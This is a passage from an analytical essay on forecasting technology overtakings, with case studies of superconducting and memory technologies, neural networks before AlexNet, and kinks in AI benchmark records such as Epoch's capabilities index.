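**Sales were too small to lower the cost, and no larger group of buyers was in reach.** This was clear for 3D XPoint by 2020, when it lost $1.59 for every dollar of revenue.

**Well-informed backers left.** Three bubble-memory makers quit the technology in a single year. This sign usually comes late, and it can be self-fulfilling because the departures take money away from the technology.

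Record-setting laboratory results were a poor guide to which technologies would overtake. Fujitsu's processor was much faster than silicon, but a computer built around it would also need memory, and the buyer would have to keep the whole machine close to absolute zero.

### A false alarm

In 1990 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer listed Josephson logic, magnetic bubble storage and the battery-powered car as technologies that had deserved a serious look before companies discarded them (quoted in Mody).

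At the time, the battery car belonged there. Its backers had already given up on it once, and the disappointing European trials and the failure of Better Place came later. Petrol engines kept improving throughout. Anyone who applied the signs above would have dismissed the battery car. But its sales in the European Union are now passing those of petrol-only and diesel-only cars, though not yet those of all cars with an engine.

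The battery car differed from the other two technologies on Landauer's list because electronics makers were paying for better batteries, while nobody outside computing was buying Josephson logic or bubble chips in quantity. So a forecaster who sees the warning signs should also check whether another industry is improving the part that holds the challenger back. This check fits the cases here, but it comes from looking back at them and has not been tried on others.

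Extreme-ultraviolet lithography was a false alarm too, since experts voted it a dead end before it succeeded. Two hand-picked cases can't give a false-alarm rate, but they show that it isn't close to zero. Suppose the signs appear in 90% of the challengers that never overtake and in 50% of those that eventually do. Starting from the 40% base rate, seeing the signs lowers the chance of overtaking to

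0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 27%

That is a real reduction, though far from a verdict.

A technology can also fail at one job and succeed at another. Bell Laboratories developed the charge-coupled device to store data, but magnetic disks quickly surpassed it. The device was also a very good light sensor, and it became a mainstay of digital cameras. The forecast that it would lose to disks was correct, but it applied only to storage.

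### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. Suppose 100 challengers are all ten years late and 20 of them eventually overtake the older technology. Historians write about those 20, so every book describes someone who persisted through ten bad years and was right. A reader would conclude that persistence works, although it failed for 80 of the 100 challengers.

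If the Josephson computer had worked, people would remember Logue as the manager who saw what 12 colleagues had missed, but his argument that bad management might be hiding a good technology would have been the same.

Museums are a partial remedy because they keep some of the technologies that failed. The Computer History Museum has a Selectron, a memory tube that the electronics company RCA designed to hold 4,096 bits. The tubes RCA could make held 256, and only one computer ever used them. But failures that reach a museum, or this section, tend to be the expensive ones. Most ideas abandoned before much money was spent on them left little trace, so famous failures are no better than famous successes as a source of base rates.

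A low chance of success doesn't by itself make the spending foolish. Landauer thought Josephson logic had deserved a real examination, and he expected people to reverse some of their decisions to discard a technology.

### What to do after a missed date

Before the target date arrives, the forecaster should write down q, the probability that a challenger which will eventually overtake would do so by that date. A challenger that will never overtake is certain to miss it. After a miss, Bayes' rule then gives

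new odds = old odds × (1 − q)

where the odds are the chance of ever overtaking divided by the chance of never doing so. A 40% chance corresponds to odds of 0.67.

| q for each date | Before any miss | After one miss | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| 80% | 40% | 12% | 3% | 0.5% |

Missing a date means little if few people believed in it, and more the safer it looked. Given the record of the lithography roadmaps, q should usually be below 50% for dates set by the challenger's makers, and lower still for their second or third date, because they have already been too optimistic.

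The forecaster should then calculate a new date from the measured gap instead of accepting the one the makers announce. Suppose a challenger started at an eighth of the incumbent's performance, promised to draw level in five years, and five years later stands at a quarter. It has made one of the three doublings it needed. At that pace the other two will take ten more years, even if its makers are again promising five. If it still stands at an eighth, the forecaster has no basis for a date and should give only a probability that it will overtake.

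The cut should be smaller than the table gives if the delay was caused by one missing part that has since arrived. It should be larger if the incumbent is now improving at least as fast as the challenger, or if tests have shown that the challenger's ceiling is lower than expected.

By early 2019, 3D XPoint had reached the market two years late, and processor support for it had come two generations late. Setting q at 50% for each delay lowers its chance of overtaking to 14%, before counting the fall in DRAM prices. That August, Handy showed a chart projecting the memory's revenues through 2023 under the heading "It is Going to Happen".

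The count of misses should restart only when the challenger's technology changes, as when extreme-ultraviolet lithography did away with the masks used in X-ray tools. A new name, budget or chief executive should not restart it.

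## Neural networks before 2012 as a test of the method

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, the largest test of recognizing objects in photographs, with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Fifteen years earlier, most machine-learning researchers were giving up on such networks. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three designers, describes this history in his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*.

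Many error rates from those years survive, so the checks in the earlier sections can be applied to what an observer could have known in 1995, 2005 and 2010. This case can show where the checks would have led to the wrong conclusion, but one case cannot validate them, especially one that people remember because neural networks won.

### The methods that networks had to beat

Neural networks of the period learned by backpropagation. The program compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection slightly. The result depends on the starting values and many settings, so two runs can produce different networks.

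The main alternative was the support vector machine (SVM), the best known of the kernel methods. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two examples are. An SVM classifies a new image by comparing it with training images:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Here x is the new image, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its class, K is the kernel and b is a constant. The sign of f gives the predicted class. Training chooses the weights αᵢ so that the gap between the two classes is as wide as possible. Most weights end up at zero, and the training images with nonzero weights are the support vectors.

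Finding these weights is a convex problem, which means the error surface is shaped like a single bowl and every run reaches the same lowest point. According to Hinton, SVMs also needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. They worked well on the small datasets that most researchers had.

SVMs and neural networks were developed side by side. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, dates the invention of the kernel SVM to 1991. She worked at Bell Labs in Larry Jackel's group, which also included Vladimir Vapnik, the SVM's leading proponent, and Yann LeCun, who was building neural networks to read handwriting. In 1995 Jackel bet Vapnik that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big neural networks work well on large datasets, and Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both men lost their bets, although they knew the evidence as well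 as anyone.

Photographs were harder to classify than digits, because two photographs of a cup may have hardly any pixels in common. Researchers therefore designed features by hand, such as counts of the edge directions in each small patch of the image. The program added these up over larger regions and passed the totals to a simple classifier, often an SVM, which was the only part that learned from labelled examples.

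### Where networks trailed and where they led

The standard test for handwritten digits is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, kept a list of results. The lowest error rates up to each year were:

| Year | Neural network | SVM alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2002 | 0.7% | 0.56% |
| 2003 | 0.4% | 0.56% |
| 2010 | 0.35% | 0.56% |
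| 2012 | 0.23% | 0.56% |

Neural networks were never far behind other methods at recognizing handwritten digits, and the lead changed more than once. SVMs and two other methods first beat an early network, LeNet-1, which had an error rate of 1.7%. Its designers responded with larger networks, which by 1998 led by ten images, a difference no larger than the measurement uncertainty.

All of these results except the 2010 record come from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image and so do not have to learn the same stroke separately for each position. Deng (2012), in *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research*, credits this structure for the networks' excellent results. In 1998 a plain network without it got 4.7% of the unprocessed digits wrong, against 1.4% for a plain SVM. Whether neural networks trailed on digits therefore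 depended on the kind of network.

Convolutional networks also needed less computation to run. The SVM that reached a 0.8% error rate in 1998 needed roughly 28 million multiplications and additions to read one digit. LeNet-5, a convolutional network with the same error rate, needed about 400,000.

The networks' lead was clearer on three-dimensional objects. In *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) built a dataset called NORB by photographing 50 toys in five categories from many angles and under different lights. They trained each method on half the toys and tested it on the other half. The convolutional network had an error rate of 6.6%, compared with 12.6% for the best SVM.

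That SVM had to work from shrunken images taken by one of the two cameras. On the full images, training had not finished after several days. Another version of the dataset had 243,000 training images, ten times as many. Because an SVM's training problem grows with the square of the number of examples, this made the problem a hundred times as large. LeCun and colleagues could not train an SVM on that version, while the network's error rate was 7.1%. They noted that convexity was of little help here. A sceptic could fairly reply that LeCun was a leading advocate of these networks and that the toys were all painted green and stood against plain backgrounds.

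Neural networks did trail on ordinary photographs. A common test was Caltech-101, with 101 kinds of object and usually 30 training images of each. In his lecture slides *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) reported that a convolutional network trained in the usual way got 20% right, while a pipeline with hand-designed filters got 59%. The network reached 54% if its layers first learned from the images without their labels.

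Hand-engineered pipelines also led on PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest from 2005 to 2012 in which programs had to find 20 kinds of object in everyday photographs. Neural networks overtook them only in the two years after AlexNet, when researchers trained a network on ImageNet and then adjusted it to the smaller PASCAL dataset.

The results fall into a pattern when one looks at the amount of training data:

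| Test | Training images per category | Network's error | Best rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, 2008 | 30 | 80% | 41% |
| ImageNet, 2012 | about 1,200 | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| NORB, 2004 | 4,860 | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| MNIST, 2003 | 6,000 | 0.4% | 0.56% |

The tests differ in too many other ways for this to count as an experiment. But an observer in 2008 could already have filled in three of the four rows, and LeCun had concluded in his slides that networks performed best where there were many labelled examples, and that only fixed features worked with 30 examples per category.

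Those slides also show why to collect results from both camps. They compare a network's 0.40% error rate on MNIST with an SVM's 0.67%, although LeCun's own website listed a 2002 SVM at 0.56%. That SVM had the benefit of straightened digits, but leaving it out made the networks' lead look larger than it was.

### Graphics processors and the contests of 2011

A graphics processor (GPU) carries out many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games, but training a neural network uses much the same arithmetic. Researchers were trying GPUs for neural networks by 2004. With good code, a GPU could eventually train an image network up to a hundred times as fast as an ordinary processor.

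In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA used a GPU to train a network with five hidden layers on MNIST digits and distorted copies of them. The network had no convolutional structure and learned by ordinary backpropagation, a method from the 1980s. Its error rate of 0.35% was the lowest at the time. A much smaller network of the same kind, also trained on distorted digits, had reached 0.7% in 2003.

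The group then moved to convolutional networks and in 2011 won contests in reading Chinese characters and recognizing German traffic signs. Its networks misidentified about 0.5% of the signs, compared with about 1.2% for human volunteers. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber described the method, which averages the predictions of several networks, as the first to come near human performance on MNIST.

These wins should have shifted opinion more than they did, though some caution was reasonable. Traffic signs and characters have fixed shapes, and the traffic-sign contest supplied about 900 training images per category. Nobody had yet shown a network beating the best pipelines on varied photographs of objects such as dogs and furniture.

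### ImageNet and what AlexNet changed

The ImageNet contest began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a benchmark with hundreds of categories and millions of images. A program could make five guesses about each photograph and was marked wrong only if none of them matched the label.

| Year | System | Error |
|---|---|---|
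| 2010 | Winner (NEC Laboratories and the University of Illinois), pipeline | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner (Xerox Research Centre Europe), pipeline | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Winner (AlexNet, University of Toronto), neural network | 16.4% |
| 2012 | Runner-up (ISI), pipeline | 26.2% |

The runner-up combined classifiers for four kinds of hand-designed feature (ImageNet results page, 2012). AlexNet's error fell to 15.3% when its designers added training images from outside the contest.

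Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet on the same plan as LeNet-5, with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and trained it by backpropagation. They changed three things.

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, 20 times as many images as in the MNIST training set. It also learned from shifted and mirrored copies of those photographs.

Training AlexNet took five to six days on two GPUs sold for gaming. LeNet-5 had taken two to three days on a single processor, but it had only 60,000 adjustable connection strengths, compared with about 60 million in AlexNet.

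In older networks, each unit had an S-shaped response that flattened at both ends, which slowed learning. AlexNet's units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, which made training several times faster. AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. This keeps units from depending on particular other units, so the network is less likely to memorize its training images.

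### Who paid for the work

Neural networks had paying customers all along. Banks began using LeCun's system to process cheques in the mid-1990s, and at one point it read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Hinton mentions that neural networks also continued to be used to detect credit-card fraud after researchers had lost interest in them.

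This niche had no obvious next step. A bank that already had a good digit reader gained little from a program that could recognize dogs, so research on photographs needed other funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a programme under Hinton in 2004 that brought together a small group of researchers, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The US National Science Foundation supported the NORB work. DARPA, the American defence research agency, paid LeCun's team and seven others to get robots to find their way across unknown ground by sight.

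Private money was scarce for anything called artificial intelligence. Funding for AI startups dried up when the 1980s boom ended, according to Communications of the ACM. Neural-network researchers generally presented their later work as machine learning instead.

The most expensive items came from people who were not trying to help neural networks. Gamers paid for the development of GPUs, and internet users supplied the photographs that ImageNet's organizers collected and had people label. Anyone who had added up only the grants for neural-network research would have missed most of what made AlexNet possible. (The research itself left almost no mark on photograph-recognition records before 2012, which matters for measuring returns to research.)

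### Hardware and data, or ideas

Hinton's explanation is mostly practical. In the 1990s, he says, computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. He says researchers also made one mistake in method by starting their networks with connection strengths that were too weak, so the correction signal faded as it passed back through the layers.

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) turns the practical explanation into a general claim. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hooker argues that neural networks fared badly for decades because ordinary processors have to move data through one narrow channel, which makes them poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications in a network. Networks began to succeed when GPUs, built for another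 purpose, turned out to be good at these multiplications. Hooker cites a Google team that used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognize cats, and another team that did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software also held neural networks back. LISP and Prolog, the most popular AI programming languages until the mid-1990s, suited systems of logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

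The best evidence for this view is from 2010, when Cireşan halved the error of a plain network by using a larger model and a faster machine. Hooker goes too far in claiming that people could not train networks with many layers on ordinary processors. LeNet-5 had several layers, and its designers trained it on an ordinary processor. Training on photographs this way would have been far too slow, and that weaker claim is enough for the argument.

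Hardware and data can't be the whole explanation, because every team in the 2012 contest had the same photographs and could have bought the same gaming cards, yet the runner-up's error rate was almost ten percentage points higher. More data and computing help only a method that can use them, and an SVM whose training problem grows with the square of the number of training examples is poorly suited to using them.

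Small changes in method could also have large effects. In one Caltech-101 experiment in LeCun's 2008 slides, a system with learned filters recognized 16% of objects when it passed the filters' outputs through an S-shaped function. Replacing that function with the absolute value, which drops the minus signs, raised the figure to 51% without extra data or faster hardware. Someone could have made that change in 1995, though few would have had a reason to try it on photographs then.

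Hooker concedes that nobody can easily tell what would have succeeded on different hardware. The argument is also open to survivorship bias, since people remember successes like AlexNet and forget methods that would have failed on any chip.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that researchers can also shape hardware by writing programs for chips that do not exist yet and so creating a market for them. Before 2012, few researchers could do this. Hooker puts the cost of a new chip at $30 million to $80 million and its development time at two to three years. Bell Labs did make chips that ran LeNet-5's predecessors at more than 1,000 characters a second, but mainstream computers improved so quickly that such specialized chips were soon out of date.

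Hardware and data probably determined when networks overtook other methods, while the ideas determined which method could benefit from them. This helps forecasting, because an outsider can track trends in computing power and dataset size more easily than predict when new ideas will arrive. LeCun (2006), in *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition*, credited both machine learning and Moore's law for recent progress in vision. Two years later he argued that, when labels were scarce, networks should first learn from unlabelled images. He was right about networks, but AlexNet won without that step, learning from labelled photographs alone.

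### The checks at three dates

An observer who applied the earlier checks would have found roughly the following:

| Check | 1995 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | About level on digits, no good test on photographs | Ahead on digits and toys, behind on photographs | The same, with ImageNet just starting |
| Rate | Too few results | Nearly equal on digits | Sharp gain from GPUs |
| Complements | Computers and datasets far too small | First GPU training, no large set of labelled photographs | Both available |
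| Funding | Bell Labs, first bank customers | Science agencies and banks | Science agencies and banks |
| Hybrids | Few | Learned features with an SVM | Speech recognition |

In 1995 neural networks were fashionable in machine learning, and the decline that Hinton describes came later, so they were not clearly the challenger. The sensible question for an observer would have been when they could handle ordinary photographs. If the observer had known that computers were a thousand times too slow, the calculation Sasson used for digital cameras would have given a good answer. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years at 18 to 24 months each, which gives a date between 2010 and 2015. But Hinton gave that factor in hindsight, and nobody in 1995 had trained a network large enough to show how much computing photographs would need.

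The choice of measure would have helped most in 2005. Neural networks would have seemed far behind to someone who looked only at Caltech-101 or PASCAL, but on MNIST alone they would have seemed to have already overtaken other methods. Comparing the benchmarks raises the question of how they differ, and the size of the training set is an obvious candidate.

The yearly rate of improvement would have misled a forecaster. The best network's error on MNIST fell by 0.11 percentage points a year between 1998 and 2003, and the best SVM's fell by 0.09 between 1998 and 2002. The difference between these rates is meaningless because the gaps in error amount to only a few dozen test images. The test was also too easy to separate the methods. By 2007, even a program that compared each digit with stored examples, allowing for small distortions, got only 0.52% wrong. Progress per unit of data was much more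 informative. "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) reported that LeNet-5's error fell as its training set grew from 15,000 to 30,000 to 60,000 digits, and predicted that the networks' advantage in speed and memory would grow with the size of training databases.

Checking the complements would have helped at all three dates, and it gives the best estimate of timing. The last complement to arrive was a large set of labelled photographs, which became available with ImageNet in 2009 and 2010. By the rule for complements, 2010 was therefore the earliest plausible date for neural networks to overtake other methods on photographs, and they did so in 2012. GPUs were also well known, but an observer in 2005 would still have had to guess that somebody was about to label a million photographs, a job that looked tedious and unrewarding at the time.

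A forecaster can infer from funding that the challenger will survive, but in this case can infer little about when it will win. An observer who saw only the shrinking number of researchers would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The departure of well-informed backers was one of the warning signs in the previous section, and by 2005 it fully applied to neural networks. Using that section's illustrative figures, it would have cut a 40% chance to 27%. The more important warning sign was absent, because the networks' results kept improving wherever data was plentiful.

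Hybrid systems were weak evidence on images. In 2007, a system that passed a network's learned features to an SVM reached 0.54% error on MNIST, hardly better than the best SVM alone and worse than the best network. Hybrid speech recognizers were better evidence, because in them a network replaced a component that engineers had refined for decades.

In 1995, a fair estimate of the chance that a neural network would hold the record on the leading photograph-recognition test ten years later would have been below 20%. In 2005 it would have been close to the 40% base rate, because the field's loss of researchers lowered the estimate and results on large datasets raised it. By late 2010, with a GPU-trained record on MNIST and a million labelled photographs available, about 70% was defensible. These estimates rely on checks chosen with knowledge of the outcome, so a forecaster in 2010 would probably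 have been less sure.

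## How an overtaking shows in the AI performance frontier

A chart of record AI scores shows only the best system at each date, so a challenger does not appear on it until it takes the lead. If I(t) is the incumbent's performance at time t and C(t) the challenger's, the frontier is

F(t) = max(I(t), C(t))

On an invented index, the incumbent stands at 100 and gains 6 points a year, while the challenger stands at 84 and gains 14:

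| Year | Incumbent | Challenger | Frontier | Frontier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 84 | 100 | |
| 1 | 106 | 98 | 106 | 6 |
| 2 | 112 | 112 | 112 | 6 |
| 3 | 118 | 126 | 126 | 14 |
| 4 | 124 | 140 | 140 | 14 |

When the challenger overtakes the incumbent, the frontier has a kink, where its slope rises from the incumbent's 6 points a year to the challenger's 14. The frontier doesn't jump, because both technologies stand at 112 when the lead changes. A challenger can pass the incumbent only if it is rising faster at that moment, so an overtaking always bends the frontier upwards. A downward bend must have another cause, such as an incumbent nearing its limit.

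### How a kink comes to look like a jump

Suppose nobody outside the challenger's laboratory sees its results until year 3. The first published score is then 126, when the old trend pointed to 118. AI Impacts, a research group that studied past technologies to judge how sudden AI progress might be, measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. For a kink that observers notice D years late, the apparent jump in years is

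(r − 1) × D

where r is the new rate divided by the old one. In the example r is 14/6, so a one-year delay looks like a jump of 1.3 years. The smallest jump that AI Impacts counts is ten years, which would take a delay of 7.5 years. But if the new technology is improving much faster, a short delay is enough. Land-speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year just before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020. At that ratio, noticing the change six weeks late would produce a ten-year jump.

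The delay can come from infrequent measurement, as when a contest runs once a year, or from laboratories keeping results to themselves. In November 2026 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment of progress at the AI company Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR's figure for the benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

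The frontier can also steepen soon after a crossover because investors move their money to the new leader. If this spending doubled the challenger's rate of improvement from year 2 in the example, the frontier would reach 140 in year 3. Annual measurements would show a gain of 28 points after gains of 6.

Some jumps are real on the chosen measure even though the technology improved gradually. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the record for crossing the Atlantic this way. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it could not fly far. In 1919, when an aeroplane could first cover the 1,600 miles without stopping, it went about four times as fast as the ships. The record jumped because years of gradual improvement in aeroplane speed did not count towards it until an aeroplane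 could make the crossing.

### Christiano and Byrnes on sudden overtaking

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that transformative AI will probably not arrive suddenly. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the economy. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within four years before it ever doubles within one.

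Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends something close to an older scenario in which a small team's system goes from "unimpressive" to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI, relies on these premises:

- A fairly simple learning algorithm can produce human-level intelligence. The human cortex is his evidence, since he thinks it runs roughly one algorithm throughout and the genome that specifies it is small.
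- Today's language models get most of their power from imitating human text, so their success doesn't mean that researchers have found this algorithm.
- The people who find it will be working with toy models that attract little attention.
- The finished system might need only one gaming graphics card, even for training, so its makers would not have to spend years raising money and building data centres.
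- It could learn a new job much as a person does, without a separate engineering project for each one.

A natural reply, based on Christiano's first premise, is that an incomplete version of the algorithm would learn badly before the complete version learned well, and people would notice and invest. The brain may also rely on many separate tricks, so that finding half of them would give a half-good system. Byrnes answers that researchers who understood the main idea could quickly find the remaining tricks in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. He concedes that valuable breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier are rare, and his examples include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

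In both scenarios, the performance of the incumbent and the challenger could improve smoothly. For the challenger to go from a tenth of the incumbent's performance to ten times its performance, the ratio between them has to double between six and seven times. That takes about 13 years if each doubling takes two years, which gives everybody time to react, but about three months if each takes two weeks. The slightly worse version would exist in both cases, but in the second it would be the best system for only a few days. Christiano's first premise therefore can't settle the dispute without evidence on how fast a new approach improves near the crossover. Byrnes's premises about cheap hardware and easy learning are claims about that speed.

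### What AI Impacts' survey supports

AI Impacts looked at 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and chess programs. It called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
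| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The last column gives a rate of 32%, but AI Impacts picked trends it thought might contain jumps and calls that rate a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. It assumes that a third of those would also meet the stricter standard, which would lower the rate to 8%.

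The number of jumps also depends on which curve researchers extend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows 11 jumps when measured against a straight or exponential trend, but none against a hyperbola. The giant steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola.

Jumps were much rarer in measures close to what people wanted from a product. Of the 16 trends in secondary features such as ship size, 11 had a large jump, while none of the six that roughly tracked a product's purpose did. This supports Christiano's view if the question is about AI's overall usefulness. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of ten years, but the one that includes AlexNet's 2012 win had only two years of earlier data.

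Fifteen of the 38 trends changed their rate of progress sharply, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The delay formula predicts this when the new rate is many times the old one and records are sparse, so it need not contradict the two-curve picture. Grace thinks a new technology may start a new rate of progress more than it causes a jump, but calls the link between jumps and rate changes a quick observation that still needs checking. If the link holds, a jump is a reason to expect unusually fast progress afterwards.

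### The 2024 break in Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined straight lines to the 17 record scores between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. This increase in the rate is usually rounded to 90%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 210%.

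The usual explanation is reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering and are trained heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. In the newest version of the index, which uses data up to 1 September 2026, the record rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 with o1-mini, while o1-preview scored 135.8. At the earlier pace, the record would normally have risen by less than 2 points in that time.

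In that newest analysis, Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning models, whose records rise by 14 points a year, and other models, whose records rise by 6. A forecast that extended the slower line from February 2025 would have given a record of about 144 in June 2026, when the actual record was 162.5.

When the first reasoning models appear, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older line's rate. That is a jump, though far too small for AI Impacts to count. Extended backwards, the lines cross around February 2024. The scores would look the same to outsiders whether reasoning models had taken the lead then and OpenAI had published nothing for seven months, or OpenAI had added a useful technique to a good model and gained a few points at once.

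### Why the break seems to come before reasoning models

The 90% interval for the date of the break ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. Taken at face value, this means reasoning models did not start the speed-up, but there are two technical reasons to doubt this conclusion.

First, Epoch AI required its two lines to join. If the frontier actually made a small jump in September and then rose more steeply, lines that must join will meet before the jump.

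Second, one of the 17 records looks misdated. The first analysis gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. The newest data lists two versions, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. The first analysis probably attached the September version's score to the May date, which would also make the break appear earlier. On another measure, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time), Epoch AI dated a 40% speed-up to October 2024, after the release.

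Non-reasoning models did speed up, however. Their record barely rose between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5, and then rose by 11 points in the following year. Their trend of 6 points a year averages these two periods. Reasoning models improved only about a quarter faster than the other models did in the second period. This comparison is rough, because the series has only ten records and some have wide margins of error, but it suggests that part of the 2024 speed-up had causes other than reasoning models.

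### Whether reasoning models are a successor

Reasoning models are a poor example of a technology that started behind. The first one in the index set the record on its release, so if the approach ever trailed, it did so inside a laboratory. Reasoning models are also still transformers. Under the removal rule for hybrids, the incumbent has not lost, because its defining part is the transformer and a reasoning model can't work without it. Under the component rule, the new training method gets the credit because it put the combined system ahead.

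The line between a successor technology and an improvement to the existing one is blurred here. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that three changes arrived within a few months: more computing while a model answers, more reinforcement learning, and written-out reasoning. Together they are probably best described as a major improvement within the transformer that changed the frontier's slope as a successor would.

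The faster progress may also have been temporary. In a forum comment, Popst suggested that laboratories were scaling up more expensive methods from a very low base, which can't continue at the same pace for long. The records stay close to a straight line up to June 2026, so no slowdown had appeared after 21 months.

### Testing for a kink

A forecaster can put a kink and a jump into one equation:

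y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − T) + d·s

Here y is the record score (or its logarithm), T is the date of the suspected break, and s is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, and d is the size of any jump. A pure kink has a positive c and a d near zero. Epoch AI's first analysis fixed d at zero and tried 5,000 values of T.

Extra terms always improve the fit to past data, so the test has to penalize them. On AIC, a standard criterion where lower is better, the joined lines scored 43.6 and a single line 48.8, which makes the joined lines about 13 times as well supported. They also beat the single line in 90% of 2,000 random resamplings of the records. This is fair evidence for a break, but the analysis tried thousands of dates, which makes it more likely that one would appear by chance, and it did not try a smooth accelerating curve.

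The 2026 report fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, forecast the following six months, and repeated this as the data grew. Separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best forecasts on three of four measures, but several smooth curves came close, so the trend may instead have steepened gradually. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It is a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The other three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

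Several things can change the slope of a performance record without any overtaking. One is a benchmark's ceiling. A common formula for a model's score is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability and b is the test's difficulty. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year. A model that starts two units above the test's difficulty scores 88%, then 95% and 98% in the next two years, so progress seems to be slowing. If testers then switch to a test four units harder, the score rises from 50% to 73% in a year, and progress seems to speed up although ability is still rising at the same rate.

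Combining many tests on one scale reduces this problem, but the scale rests on assumptions. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where equal steps in score need not mean equal steps in ability. Stretching the scale smoothly can turn a straight line into an accelerating one, though not into one with a sharp corner. However, 17 records are too few to tell a sharp corner from a gentle bend.

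Frequent releases can also make progress look faster, and Epoch AI checked for this by filling in the days between records. Higher spending is harder to rule out, but plotting the same scores against computing or research effort can test for it. If the bend disappears, higher spending caused it, and the bend is not evidence of a higher returns parameter.

The most direct evidence of an overtaking is the challenger's own performance over time, which should already be rising faster than the frontier while still below it. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds in the 1950s could have forecast the leap in weapons delivery that came with the first intercontinental missile in 1957. Tracking challengers this way in AI requires regularly testing small and unfashionable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that the index prioritizes frontier models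 and covers smaller ones less well.

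## Correcting measured returns to AI research for hidden progress

Effort spent on a trailing approach can distort estimates of how productive AI research is. Forecasters use these estimates to judge whether progress in AI software would keep speeding up or eventually slow down if AI were doing the improving.

### The returns parameter

The returns parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency doubles when the same performance takes half as much computing. If r is 2, going from 10 researcher-years of cumulative effort to 20 makes the software four times as efficient.

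The equation behind r comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the economy as a whole. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

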